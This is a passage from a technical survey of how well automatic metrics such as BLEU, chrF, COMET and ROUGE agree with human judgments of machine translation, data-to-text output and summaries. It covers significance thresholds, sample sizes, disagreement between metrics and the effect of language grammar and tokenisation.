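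Every metric was less accurate on the newer Microsoft evaluations, although the metrics had not changed. From the 2019–2021 system pairs to the 2022–2023 pairs, accuracy fell from 73.9% to 61.3% for BLEU, from 81.5% to 71.1% for COMET-22 and from 84.3% to 74.5% for COMETKiwi-22. The researchers suggest three possible reasons: newer systems are closer in quality, the texts came from more than ten new domains, and a new rating protocol may have changed how people score. They don't compare accuracy between the two periods for pairs with equal differences in human score, which would help to separate these causes.

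They advised using COMETKiwi-22 as the main metric and never comparing unrelated systems with BLEU or chrF. This advice has not held up outside the conditions they tested, since chrF did far better than COMETKiwi-22 at WMT25. The Microsoft data contained hardly any systems based on large language models, and the researchers had removed languages that the encoders behind the learned metrics don't support. The data therefore had little or no coverage of situations in which COMETKiwi-22 later failed.

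### Significant to the metric and significant to people

Lavie and colleagues estimated more recent thresholds from WMT25, using pairs of systems in the fourteen language pairs with references. They asked how large a score difference must be before it probably corresponds to a statistically significant difference in the human ratings. They used isotonic regression, which fits a line that never falls. Suppose the human ratings differ significantly in 40% of system pairs 1 BLEU point apart, 70% of those 2 points apart, 60% at 3 points and 90% at 4. A larger score difference shouldn't be weaker evidence, so if each group has the same number of pairs, the method averages the two middle values and returns 40%, 65%, 65% and 90%. The threshold is the smallest score difference at which the line reaches 80%.

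The same calculation with significance tests on the metric scores gives much smaller thresholds. COMET-22 and COMETKiwi-22 are on a scale of 0 to 1 here, so 0.017 corresponds to 1.7 points in the Microsoft table.

| Metric | 80% chance that people see a significant difference | 80% chance that the score difference is significant | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 3.0 | 0.87 | 3.4 |
| chrF | 2.8 | 0.66 | 4.2 |
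| COMET-22 | 0.017 | 0.0041 | 4.1 |
| MetricX-25 | 2.9 | 0.64 | 4.5 |
| GPT-4.1 as a judge | 6.1 | 1.5 | 4.1 |
| COMETKiwi-22 | 0.048 | 0.0046 | 10 |

A significance test on metric scores repeatedly resamples the segments of the test set and recalculates the difference between two systems each time. If system B scores higher than system A in nearly every resample, its lead is significant, meaning that the metric would probably also score B higher on other texts of the same kind. Readers may still not prefer B, because a metric that favors some trait of B's output, such as wording close to the reference, will favor it on the next test set too.

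A larger test set lowers the score difference needed for statistical significance without making the metric any better. Four times as many segments would roughly halve the required difference. Kocmi and colleagues showed this with three pairs of systems from WMT 2023. As they drew larger test sets, the difference in COMETKiwi-22 scores stayed about the same while its p-value kept falling. With enough text, almost any difference becomes significant, including ones that no reader would notice.

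The threshold for a significant human preference is higher because the metric has to favour the right system and the real difference has to be large enough for the available ratings to detect. At WMT25, a system leading by 1.5 BLEU points would probably keep its lead on new text, but the chance of a significant human preference was below 80%. *Tangled up in BLEU* found the same gap in older data. When BLEU differed significantly but by less than 3 points, human ratings showed no significant difference in more than half of the system pairs. Some of those pairs may have differed in quality but had too few ratings to confirm it.

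These thresholds don't measure how good a metric is. Even the sentinel that uses only the translation has a threshold, 0.23 points on its own scale, because some pairs of systems differ so much that its scores reflect the gap. COMETKiwi-22's ratio of 10 is more informative because it means that people can't see many of the differences that are statistically significant for the metric.

The COMET-22 threshold is also much higher at WMT25 than in the Microsoft data, at 1.7 points compared with 0.56. The WMT25 standard is stricter, since human judgments must differ significantly and not merely favor the same system. But the stricter standard also applies to BLEU, whose threshold rose only from 2.34 to 3.0. In the Microsoft data, 1 point of COMET-22 corresponded to about 4.2 points of BLEU at the 80% level, compared with about 1.8 at WMT25. Systems tuned to COMET could cause such a change. Whatever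 the cause, the ratio between two metrics' thresholds in one collection of systems can't be assumed to hold in another.

### One threshold for fourteen language pairs

Lavie and colleagues pooled the fourteen language pairs to keep the results easy to read, whereas WMT had previously analysed each pair separately. Pooling can hide large differences between languages, as an earlier analysis shows. *Beyond Correlation: Making Sense of the Score Differences of New MT Evaluation Metrics* (Lo, Knowles and Goutte, 2023) introduced the isotonic method using human ratings from WMT 2019 to 2022. Over all languages, a lead of 2 BLEU points gave a 56% chance of a significant difference in human ratings. An 80% chance required a lead of 5.5 points over all languages, 8.0 for translation into English alone, and 3.6 for a group of twelve other languages with alphabetic or similar scripts, including Czech,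 Hausa and Russian.

A team that used the pooled threshold of 5.5 points would therefore be too confident about English output and too cautious about Czech. This difference may not be due to language alone, since noisy crowd ratings of English output would also make significant results rarer. The overall threshold has since fallen from 5.5 to 3.0 points, but the systems, the rating protocol and the method had all changed by 2025, so the drop doesn't mean that BLEU has improved. The newer method counts a metric's wrong order as correct if the human difference isn't significant.

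The score difference needed for statistical significance varies by metric. In *An Automatic Evaluation of the WMT22 General Machine Translation Task* (2022), Benjamin Marie found that every BLEU difference above 0.9 points was significant at the 5% level, but a COMET difference of 2.6 points was not significant for translation into English from Livonian, a nearly extinct language of Latvia.

Pooling also hides differences between languages in how strongly a learned metric responds to errors. The results of *XQ-MEval* suggest that WMT25's COMET-22 threshold of 1.7 points would correspond to about one extra major error in every three French sentences, but one in every two Sinhala sentences. In Egyptian Arabic, no threshold for COMETKiwi-22 would help, because the metric ranked the systems in almost reverse order, so a larger lead would favor the wrong system more strongly.

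### A local check of two close systems

Suppose a team has two systems, A and B, that translate from English into Hausa, and B scores 1.5 chrF points higher than A. The Microsoft thresholds suggest that people would agree with this ranking a little less than 80% of the time, but those thresholds come from other systems and mostly other languages. The team can instead ask people directly which system translates better.

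In the simplest design, both systems translate the same segments and one person scores both translations of each segment from 0 to 100, without knowing which system wrote which. The team then subtracts A's score from B's. This removes the difficulty of the segment and the strictness of the rater, which affect both scores. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true average difference δ with a two-sided test at the 5% level, it needs about

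n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (s/δ)² = 7.85 × (s/δ)²

segments, where s is the standard deviation of the paired differences. A pilot with 50 segments gives a rough value for s. If s is 25 points, the numbers are:

| True difference | Segments | Ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 200 | 400 |
| 3 points | 550 | 1,100 |
| 2 points | 1,230 | 2,460 |
| 1 point | 4,900 | 9,800 |

The team should choose δ as the smallest improvement that would justify replacing A. With δ at 3 points, 1,100 ratings would cost about $200 at the rate SSA-MTE, an African data set, paid its raters. Segments from the same document tend to resemble each other, so the team should sample many documents or rate more segments in total. With five segments per document and a correlation of 0.1 between their score differences, it would need 770 segments instead of 550, or 1.4 times as many. For a fixed number of ratings, rating new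 segments reduces the uncertainty more than rating old ones again.

By the same formula, with s at 25, an evaluation of 500 sentences, which was typical at Microsoft, has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 3.1 points. With 250 segments, the minimum that Lo, Knowles and Goutte accepted, the difference must be 4.4 points for the same chance of detection. Many of the system pairs whose human scores did not differ significantly may therefore have had a real difference of 1 or 2 points.

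Suppose the team rates 550 segments from separate documents and B is ahead by 3.4 points on average. The 95% interval runs from 1.3 to 5.5, so the team can adopt B. The team has learned much less about chrF, which has ranked one pair correctly, something a random guess would do half the time. Estimating chrF's accuracy on close Hausa systems would take many such comparisons. Even 16 correct rankings out of 20 would leave an interval from 56% to 94%.

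If B were ahead by only 1 point, the interval would run from about –1.1 to 3.1. The team could then rule out a large advantage for B, but it couldn't say that chrF was wrong or that the systems were equally good. If people clearly preferred A, chrF would have ranked the systems wrongly. One such error is unsurprising for a metric that is right 80% of the time. Three in a row would happen by chance less than 1% of the time at that rate, so after three the team should stop relying on the published figure.

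The same ratings are more informative about how chrF handles single translations. The team can count how often chrF gives the higher score to the translation that people preferred. With 550 segments, that rate would be accurate to within about 4 percentage points. If it is low, second ratings of 100 segments would show whether two people agree with each other more often than chrF agrees with people.

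The team can also look for a bias towards one system. Suppose people gave both translations the same score in 120 segments, and chrF scored A's higher in 84 of them. An even split would be 60, and chance would almost never produce a gap that large. Since people preferred B overall, small quality differences hidden by the tied scores should, if anything, favour B. This would be good evidence that chrF overrates something in A's style, and that its 1.5-point difference understates B's advantage.

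## Summarisation and data-to-text studies

A translation should carry over everything in the source, so two good translations of a sentence usually have much in common. The writer of a summary also chooses what to keep, so two good summaries of the same article may share few facts, let alone words. String-based metrics should therefore be less accurate for summaries than for translations. Data-to-text systems turn a database entry, such as a restaurant's location and price range, into a sentence. This task is closer to translation because the entry fixes the content and only the wording varies.

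### Descriptions of hotels and restaurants

Novikova, Dušek and colleagues (2017), in *Why We Need New Evaluation Metrics for NLG*, tested 21 metrics on 2,460 English outputs about hotels and restaurants from three data-to-text systems. Three crowd workers rated each output from 1 to 6 for informativeness, naturalness and overall quality, and the researchers used the median rating. Within the output of a single system on a single data set, the highest correlation with the ratings was 0.33, for a metric that counted the words in each sentence. The best string-based metric reached 0.30.

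The researchers then divided the outputs into bad (a median rating of 1 or 2), average (3 or 4) and good (5 or 6). For informativeness, the correlations of BLEU, ROUGE and similar metrics with human ratings ranged from 0.3 to 0.5 among the bad outputs but barely reached 0.2 among the average and good ones. The pattern was the same for naturalness and quality.

A plausible explanation for the higher correlations on bad outputs is that a bad output often lacks the words that any correct sentence would need, while average and good outputs differ in ways that shared words don't capture. A narrower range of ratings doesn't easily explain the difference, because each group covers two points of the scale. Ratings of good outputs may still have varied less, if most were 6, but the correlations were similarly low for average outputs. The small number of bad outputs is also an unlikely cause. At most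 7% of the outputs were bad, or about 170, and a correlation of 0.4 over that many has a 95% confidence interval from 0.27 to 0.52.

A low metric score does not reliably identify a bad sentence. One system wrote "well there is a hotel with internet access called the donatello", where the reference was "the donatello has internet". People gave it a 6, but the string-based metrics, rescaled to the same range, averaged 1.4. Another sentence was garbled, mentioning the riverside twice and leaving out the type of food. People gave it a 1, but the metrics averaged 2.4.

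The mix of good and bad outputs also affects comparisons between systems. Metric scores often correlated weakly with human ratings for RNNLG, a neural system that produced very few bad outputs. These low correlations are weak evidence that the metrics score RNNLG's sentences less accurately than another system's sentences of the same quality.

More references did not clearly improve agreement between metrics and human judgment. The two data sets averaging 5.35 references per input had lower agreement than the one with two. Novikova and colleagues suggest that with many references, almost any wording matches one of them. The data sets also differ in sentence length and content, and some references contain errors such as "childs", so the number of references may not be the cause.

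### Disagreement between metrics

Researchers in summarisation long relied on human ratings from the Text Analysis Conference (TAC), which ran shared tasks in 2008 and 2009. By 2019, the best systems from those years had become baselines. In *Studying Summarization Evaluation Metrics in the Appropriate Scoring Range*, Peyrard (2019) wanted to know whether metrics still worked on better summaries, for which no human ratings existed. He measured how well the metrics agreed with each other, because two metrics that rank the same summaries in opposite orders cannot both be right.

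To obtain better summaries, he used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly recombines sentences from the articles and keeps the combinations that a chosen metric scores highest. This produced an average of 1,763 summaries per topic. He kept those that beat LexRank, an older summariser, on at least one of five metrics, which left 102 per topic. Kendall's τ between ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L was 0.71 for the full set and –0.19 for the summaries he kept. Between ROUGE-2 and JS-2, which compares how often two-word sequences occur in two texts, τ fell from 0.87 to 0.28.

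Peyrard argues that a narrower range can't explain why the metrics agree less on high-scoring summaries. Those summaries cover 38% of the full scoring range, while the older human-rated ones, on which the metrics agree well, cover only 35%. But the width of a range reflects only its two most extreme summaries, and correlation also depends on how the rest are spread.

His selection rule would also lower the agreement by itself. It admits a summary with a high ROUGE-2 score even if its ROUGE-L score is poor, or vice versa, but excludes one that is mediocre on every metric. This removes many of the summaries on which the metrics agree. If two metrics had normally distributed scores and a τ of 0.71, keeping only the 6% of summaries that pass an equally strict threshold on either metric would lower τ to about 0.2. The real set probably contained even more disagreement, because the search had optimised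 each summary for one metric at a time.

In *Metrics also Disagree in the Low Scoring Range*, Bhandari, Gour and colleagues (2020) repeated the analysis with bands of equal width. They averaged each summary's scores over all metrics and divided each document's scoring range into thirds. They used the TAC data and CNN/DailyMail, a collection of news articles whose published highlights serve as reference summaries. The table gives Kendall's τ between ROUGE-2 and three other metrics.

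| Data | Compared with ROUGE-2 | Full range | Low third | Middle third | Top third |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAC | ROUGE-L | 0.69 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.49 |
| TAC | JS-2 | 0.83 | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| TAC | BERTScore | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| CNN/DailyMail | ROUGE-L | 0.77 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| CNN/DailyMail | JS-2 | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.56 |
| CNN/DailyMail | BERTScore | 0.70 | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.36 |

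Agreement between metrics falls in every narrow quality band, including the lowest. On TAC, all fifteen pairs of metrics agreed better in the top third than in the low third, the opposite of what Peyrard's conclusion suggests. On CNN/DailyMail, eight pairs agreed less in the top third and seven agreed more. Bhandari and colleagues conclude that agreement depends on the width of the quality range and little on its position. They averaged only statistically significant values of τ, which may have raised the figures for the narrow bands, but they did this for all three thirds.

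The two studies don't contradict Novikova and colleagues, because neither compares metric scores with human judgments separately for good and bad summaries. Metrics can agree with each other and still be wrong. ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L, for example, had a τ of about 0.8 with each other in every band, probably because they count mostly the same words.

Bhandari and colleagues also found that metrics agreed less on articles whose reference summaries used many words not in the article. In such cases the reference may be only one of many suitable wordings. The candidate summaries consisted of sentences copied from the articles, so the result may not apply to systems that write their own.

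### Human ratings of newer systems

The same group collected the missing human ratings in *Re-evaluating Evaluation in Text Summarization* (Bhandari, Gour and colleagues, 2020). Crowd workers evaluated summaries that 25 systems produced for 100 CNN/DailyMail articles. Eleven systems were extractive, which copy sentences from the article, and fourteen were abstractive, which write new ones. The researchers split each reference summary into about ten short facts, and the workers marked which of them a reader could infer from the system's summary.

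For example, one reference describes Bayern Munich's win over Porto in a football match. A system's summary covered seven of the reference's thirteen facts, including the score and the number of goals Thomas Müller had scored in the competition. It missed the overall result across two matches and the megaphone Müller used to lead the celebrations. It also named the stadium and gave Müller's age, but got no credit for these facts because they weren't in the reference.

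The protocol is precise, but it measures how much of the reference a summary covers. ROUGE measures nearly the same thing, so it should agree better with this protocol than with readers who judge a summary against the article. This may be one reason ROUGE-2 ranked these systems more accurately than any other metric tested.

When the researchers compared only the strongest systems, the metrics' agreement with human scores depended on whether the systems were abstractive or extractive. Among abstractive systems, ROUGE-2 correlated highly with the human scores no matter how few systems remained. Among extractive systems, the ROUGE metrics' correlations rose as weaker systems were removed. But when the researchers mixed the two types, every metric's correlation fell, and some became negative.

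Range restriction can't produce either the rise or the negative values. A systematic difference in how metrics score extractive and abstractive systems could explain the result for the mixture. If ROUGE-2 scores extractive systems two points too high relative to abstractive ones, the error hardly matters between systems ten points apart, but it can reverse the order of the best few. BLEU had a similar problem in Microsoft's data, where it ranked successive versions of one system much more accurately than it ranked unrelated systems. The researchers did no significance tests here because there were so few systems, so chance could also explain some of these results.

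The 2009 TAC data offer better evidence of a faulty metric. ROUGE-2 correlated negatively with human ratings whenever the researchers limited the comparison to fewer than 50 of the top systems, but JS-2 remained reliable. Both metrics were tested on the same systems and against the same ratings, so neither a narrow range nor noisy raters can fully explain why only ROUGE-2 failed. On the newer data, ROUGE-2 did well, while JS-2's correlation for extractive systems was only about 0.1. A metric that works on one collection of systems may therefore fail on another, even in the same language and on similar news text.

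Metrics could also agree with human ratings more closely on single summaries than on whole systems. MoverScore, which compares word embeddings, had a correlation with human ratings of 0.74 among extractive summaries of the same article but only 0.05 among the eleven extractive systems. The systems probably chose different sentences for each article but were about equally good on average, so MoverScore could distinguish their summaries of one article but had little difference between systems to detect. Rater disagreement is a less likely explanation. Raters did agree less on extractive summaries than on abstractive ones (Krippendorff's α of 0.57 and 0.72), but noisy ratings should lower the correlation among summaries more than the one among systems. With only eleven systems, the 95% interval around 0.05 runs from –0.57 to 0.63, so MoverScore may rank systems better than this result suggests.

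### Small ROUGE differences and GPT-3

Deutsch and colleagues showed that ROUGE's agreement with human judgment depends heavily on easy comparisons. Over all pairs of systems, ROUGE-1's τ was 0.45 in SummEval and 0.73 in Bhandari and colleagues' collection, but it was close to zero in both for pairs less than half a point apart. The near-zero result in SummEval is based on only 24 of the 120 pairs, of which ROUGE-1 ordered about 13 as people did. The 95% interval for the share ordered correctly is 35% to 72%, and it would be wider if it accounted for many pairs sharing a system. ROUGE may therefore be useless for differences this small, or it may be right more than two thirds of the time.

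The human ratings limit the precision further. When Deutsch and colleagues repeatedly resampled the 100 rated articles, two human rankings of the same systems agreed with a τ of at most about 0.8 to 0.85. At that level, rating different articles would reverse the order of 9 to 12 of SummEval's 120 system pairs, probably mostly pairs of similar quality. Deutsch and colleagues suggest collecting direct comparisons between similar systems instead of rating systems of widely varying quality.

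They still expect ROUGE to be useful for guiding progress over many years, because small gains add up to a large difference, and ROUGE usually ranks systems correctly when the difference is large. This works only while newer systems improve in ways that increase their overlap with the reference summaries. In 2022, Tanya Goyal, Junyi Jessy Li and Greg Durrett found that people preferred GPT-3's news summaries to those of systems trained on reference summaries, although GPT-3 had lower ROUGE scores. ROUGE ranked these systems wrongly even though the gap in quality was large enough for people to see.

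The GPT-3 result resembles the WMT 2020 test in which BLEU's correlation fell after the organisers added an excellent human translation. In both cases the strongest texts did not follow the wording of the reference. But the problem may be worse in summarisation, because GPT-3 could also select different facts from those in the reference. A system trained on CNN/DailyMail also learns the style of that dataset's highlights, which raises its ROUGE scores but may not matter to readers.

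### Content, language and faithfulness

Agreement also depends on what people rate. According to *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (2023), three experts scored each of SummEval's 1,700 summaries for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. A consistent summary states nothing the article doesn't support. Deutsch and colleagues used only the relevance scores, so their results don't show how well ROUGE detects false statements or poor structure.

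On the TAC data, Peyrard reports correlations with both the Pyramid score, which measures how much of the important content from several references a summary contains, and responsiveness, an overall score on a five-point scale. All five metrics correlated more strongly with the Pyramid scores. ROUGE-2's τ was 0.451 for Pyramid and 0.391 for responsiveness, and ROUGE-L's was 0.392 and 0.353. The gap may arise because Pyramid is closer to what the metrics measure, but a single overall score is probably also noisier.

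Novikova and colleagues say that metrics are reliable at the system level, but each of their three data-to-text data sets contains only two systems, and the results depend on which dimension of the text humans rated. The string-based metrics gave the higher score to the system with higher average informativeness in all three comparisons, to the more natural system in two, and to the system with higher overall quality in one. Some of the differences in human ratings were tiny, such as 4.54 against 4.53 for quality. Choosing between the systems at random would match the informativeness ratings in all three comparisons one time in eight.

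String-based metrics are particularly weak on faithfulness. If a 50-word summary names the wrong politician, only one or two words are wrong, so its ROUGE-1 precision falls by at most 4 percentage points. Leaving out a correct but minor detail could lower the score more. *A Critical Look at Meta-evaluating Summarisation Evaluation Metrics* (2024) found that research had moved towards testing metrics on faithfulness, but that most of the test data still came from news. It is therefore unclear how well the metrics work for summaries of meetings or medical records, where readers may need different information.

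A single correlation for summary quality can hide opposite results on two dimensions, because a summary can be faithful and well written but still omit the article's main point. This problem is milder in translation. MQM combines accuracy and fluency errors into one penalty, and an accurate translation usually contains the right information.

### Eight languages and four types of grammar

Human ratings of summaries in languages other than English are scarce. In 2021, Fajri Koto and colleagues compared metrics in eight languages and found that BERTScore worked well in all of them when it used multilingual BERT. In 2024, Jessica Forde and colleagues found standard metrics unreliable in English, Chinese and Indonesian, especially in the last two. *SEAHORSE* (2023) provides ratings in six languages, and metrics trained on these ratings did well on two other collections, TRUE and mFACE.

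Mondshine, Paz-Argaman and Tsarfaty (2025), in *Beyond N-Grams*, chose eight languages for their grammar. Most words in isolating languages such as Chinese have a single meaningful part. Agglutinative languages such as Turkish build words from parts with clear boundaries, while fusional languages merge several meanings into one ending. In the Spanish *habló* ("he spoke"), for example, the *ó* marks both the past tense and the third person singular. Arabic and Hebrew are more strongly fusional than Spanish. The last column of the table gives the share of summary words that do not appear in the article.

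| Language | Type | New words in summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | isolating | 27.5% |
| Yoruba | isolating | 38.9% |
| Japanese | agglutinative | 24.3% |
| Turkish | agglutinative | 41.8% |
| Spanish | weakly fusional | 28.0% |
| Ukrainian | weakly fusional | 42.0% |
| Arabic | strongly fusional | 47.7% |
| Hebrew | strongly fusional | 45.1% |

In one study, GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 each summarised 400 news articles per language. Three people rated every summary from 1 to 4 for coherence and for completeness (how well it covered the main ideas). Metrics that count shared words agreed less with human ratings in fusional languages than in isolating and agglutinative ones. An earlier study found negative correlations between ROUGE and human ratings in Hebrew.

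COMET did better than the other neural metrics, and in the low-resource languages it also beat the word-counting ones. The choice of languages may explain why this differs from the translation results for Africa, where COMET-22 often did worse than chrF++. Mondshine and colleagues define a low-resource language as one that makes up less than 0.1% of GPT-3's training text, and their group consists of Turkish, Ukrainian, Hebrew and Yoruba. XLM-R, the usual encoder for COMET, was trained on the first three. The result is therefore weak evidence of how COMET performs in languages such as Luo, which XLM-R doesn't cover.

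COMET was also trained on ratings of translations, which include no examples of a summary that omits the main point. Its good results suggest that detecting similar meaning and fluent text is useful in both translation and summarisation.

Besides grammar, new words may help explain the low agreement in Arabic and Hebrew. Summaries in these two languages had the largest shares of words that don't appear in the article, and Bhandari and colleagues found that metrics agree less with each other when references contain many such words. The two explanations are hard to separate because a Hebrew word from the article counts as new if its prefix or ending has changed. Turkish and Ukrainian have nearly equal shares of new words, so comparing them would be more informative than comparing Turkish with Hebrew.

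Scores in a first round of ratings were too close together, so the researchers damaged a third of the summaries to widen the range of quality. To reduce completeness, they replaced names with others from the article and inserted an unrelated sentence. To reduce coherence, they reordered sentences and replaced nouns and verbs with their dictionary forms. The correlations therefore come from a more varied set of summaries than the two models wrote, and agreement on the undamaged ones alone would probably be lower.

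This damage also differs between languages. Putting every verb into its dictionary form ruins a Hebrew sentence but changes almost nothing in Chinese, where verbs have no endings. The Hebrew summaries should therefore have varied more in coherence, and the damaged words should have matched the reference less often. Both effects would tend to raise ROUGE's agreement with people in Hebrew, so the low agreement in fusional languages is more convincing.

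Mondshine and colleagues calculate that a study needs about 400 samples per language to detect significant effects, compared with the 150 that Koto and colleagues used. Comparing two languages requires even more samples. With 400 summaries in each language, two weak correlations must differ by about 0.14 for the difference to be significant at the 5% level, and with 150 by about 0.23.

### Splitting words before counting them

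Some of ROUGE's poor results outside English come from the software that computes it. Mondshine and colleagues note that some versions discard characters outside the Latin alphabet. For a Hebrew summary, such a program would compare little more than numbers and any names in Latin letters, so a near-zero correlation with human judgments would not be evidence about Hebrew grammar or the value of counting shared words.

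Even when a program reads the text correctly, its score depends on how it splits the text into words. Hebrew attaches "and" and "the" to the following word, so *habayit* means "the house" and *vehabayit* means "and the house". If the reference has *habayit* and the summary has *vehabayit*, ROUGE-1 finds no match. If a tokeniser first splits them into *ha-bayit* and *ve-ha-bayit*, both parts of the reference word match. Mondshine and colleagues report that suitable tokenisation substantially reduced the problem in strongly fusional languages and could reverse negative correlations with human ratings. The summaries and ratings stayed the same, so much of the apparent failure came from how the metric divided the text.

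The effect of grammar on string-based metrics is therefore partly avoidable, which is consistent with chrF++ outperforming BLEU in the African and Indian translation data. But a Hebrew tokeniser depends on tools that don't exist for many other languages.

Lemmatisation goes further and replaces each word with its dictionary form, so that the Spanish *habló* and *hablaron* ("they spoke") both become *hablar*. A correct summary in a different tense then matches the reference, but so does one with a grammatical error. Lemmatised ROUGE-1 would give a summary the same score before and after Mondshine and colleagues damaged it to reduce coherence, because it ignores word forms and sentence order. Lemmatisation may therefore improve agreement on content while making the metric unable to detect bad grammar.

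Recent multilingual work still processes languages differently. *Understanding LLM Behavior in Multi-Target Cross-Lingual Summarization* (2026) reduces words to their stems in thirteen languages, including Turkish and Arabic, but uses a separate tokeniser for Korean and a default one for Khmer. Because of these differences, a higher ROUGE score in Turkish than in Khmer doesn't show that the Turkish summaries are better. The paper uses an LLM judge as its main metric and reports ROUGE and BERTScore only so that later studies can compare their results.

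### The same summaries in thirty languages

In *Rethinking Efficient Multilingual Text Summarization Meta-Evaluation* (2024), researchers translated RoSE, a collection of English summaries with human ratings, into 30 languages and tested metrics on every version. This avoids many of the problems of comparing languages, because every version has the same ratings and the same differences in content. If a metric agrees less with the ratings in one language than in another, the cause cannot be noisier raters or a narrower range of summaries.

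Agreement still varied between languages, and neural metrics generally beat string-based ones outside English. The variation supports the view that some languages are harder for the metrics themselves. Translation quality remains a source of uncertainty, because translation could have removed a good detail or added an error that the original raters never saw. The researchers checked this by translating the texts back into English and testing whether the metrics gave consistent results. This check would probably miss some errors, because a translation system can turn ungrammatical Hebrew back into fluent English.

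Translating the texts into English and scoring them there worked best. This suggests that a metric's weakness in another language can reduce agreement with human judgment more than machine translation errors do. But the test may favour this approach, since the summaries began as English text and were probably easy to translate back. A system that writes directly in Yoruba could make grammatical mistakes that disappear in translation, and its English score would then be too high.
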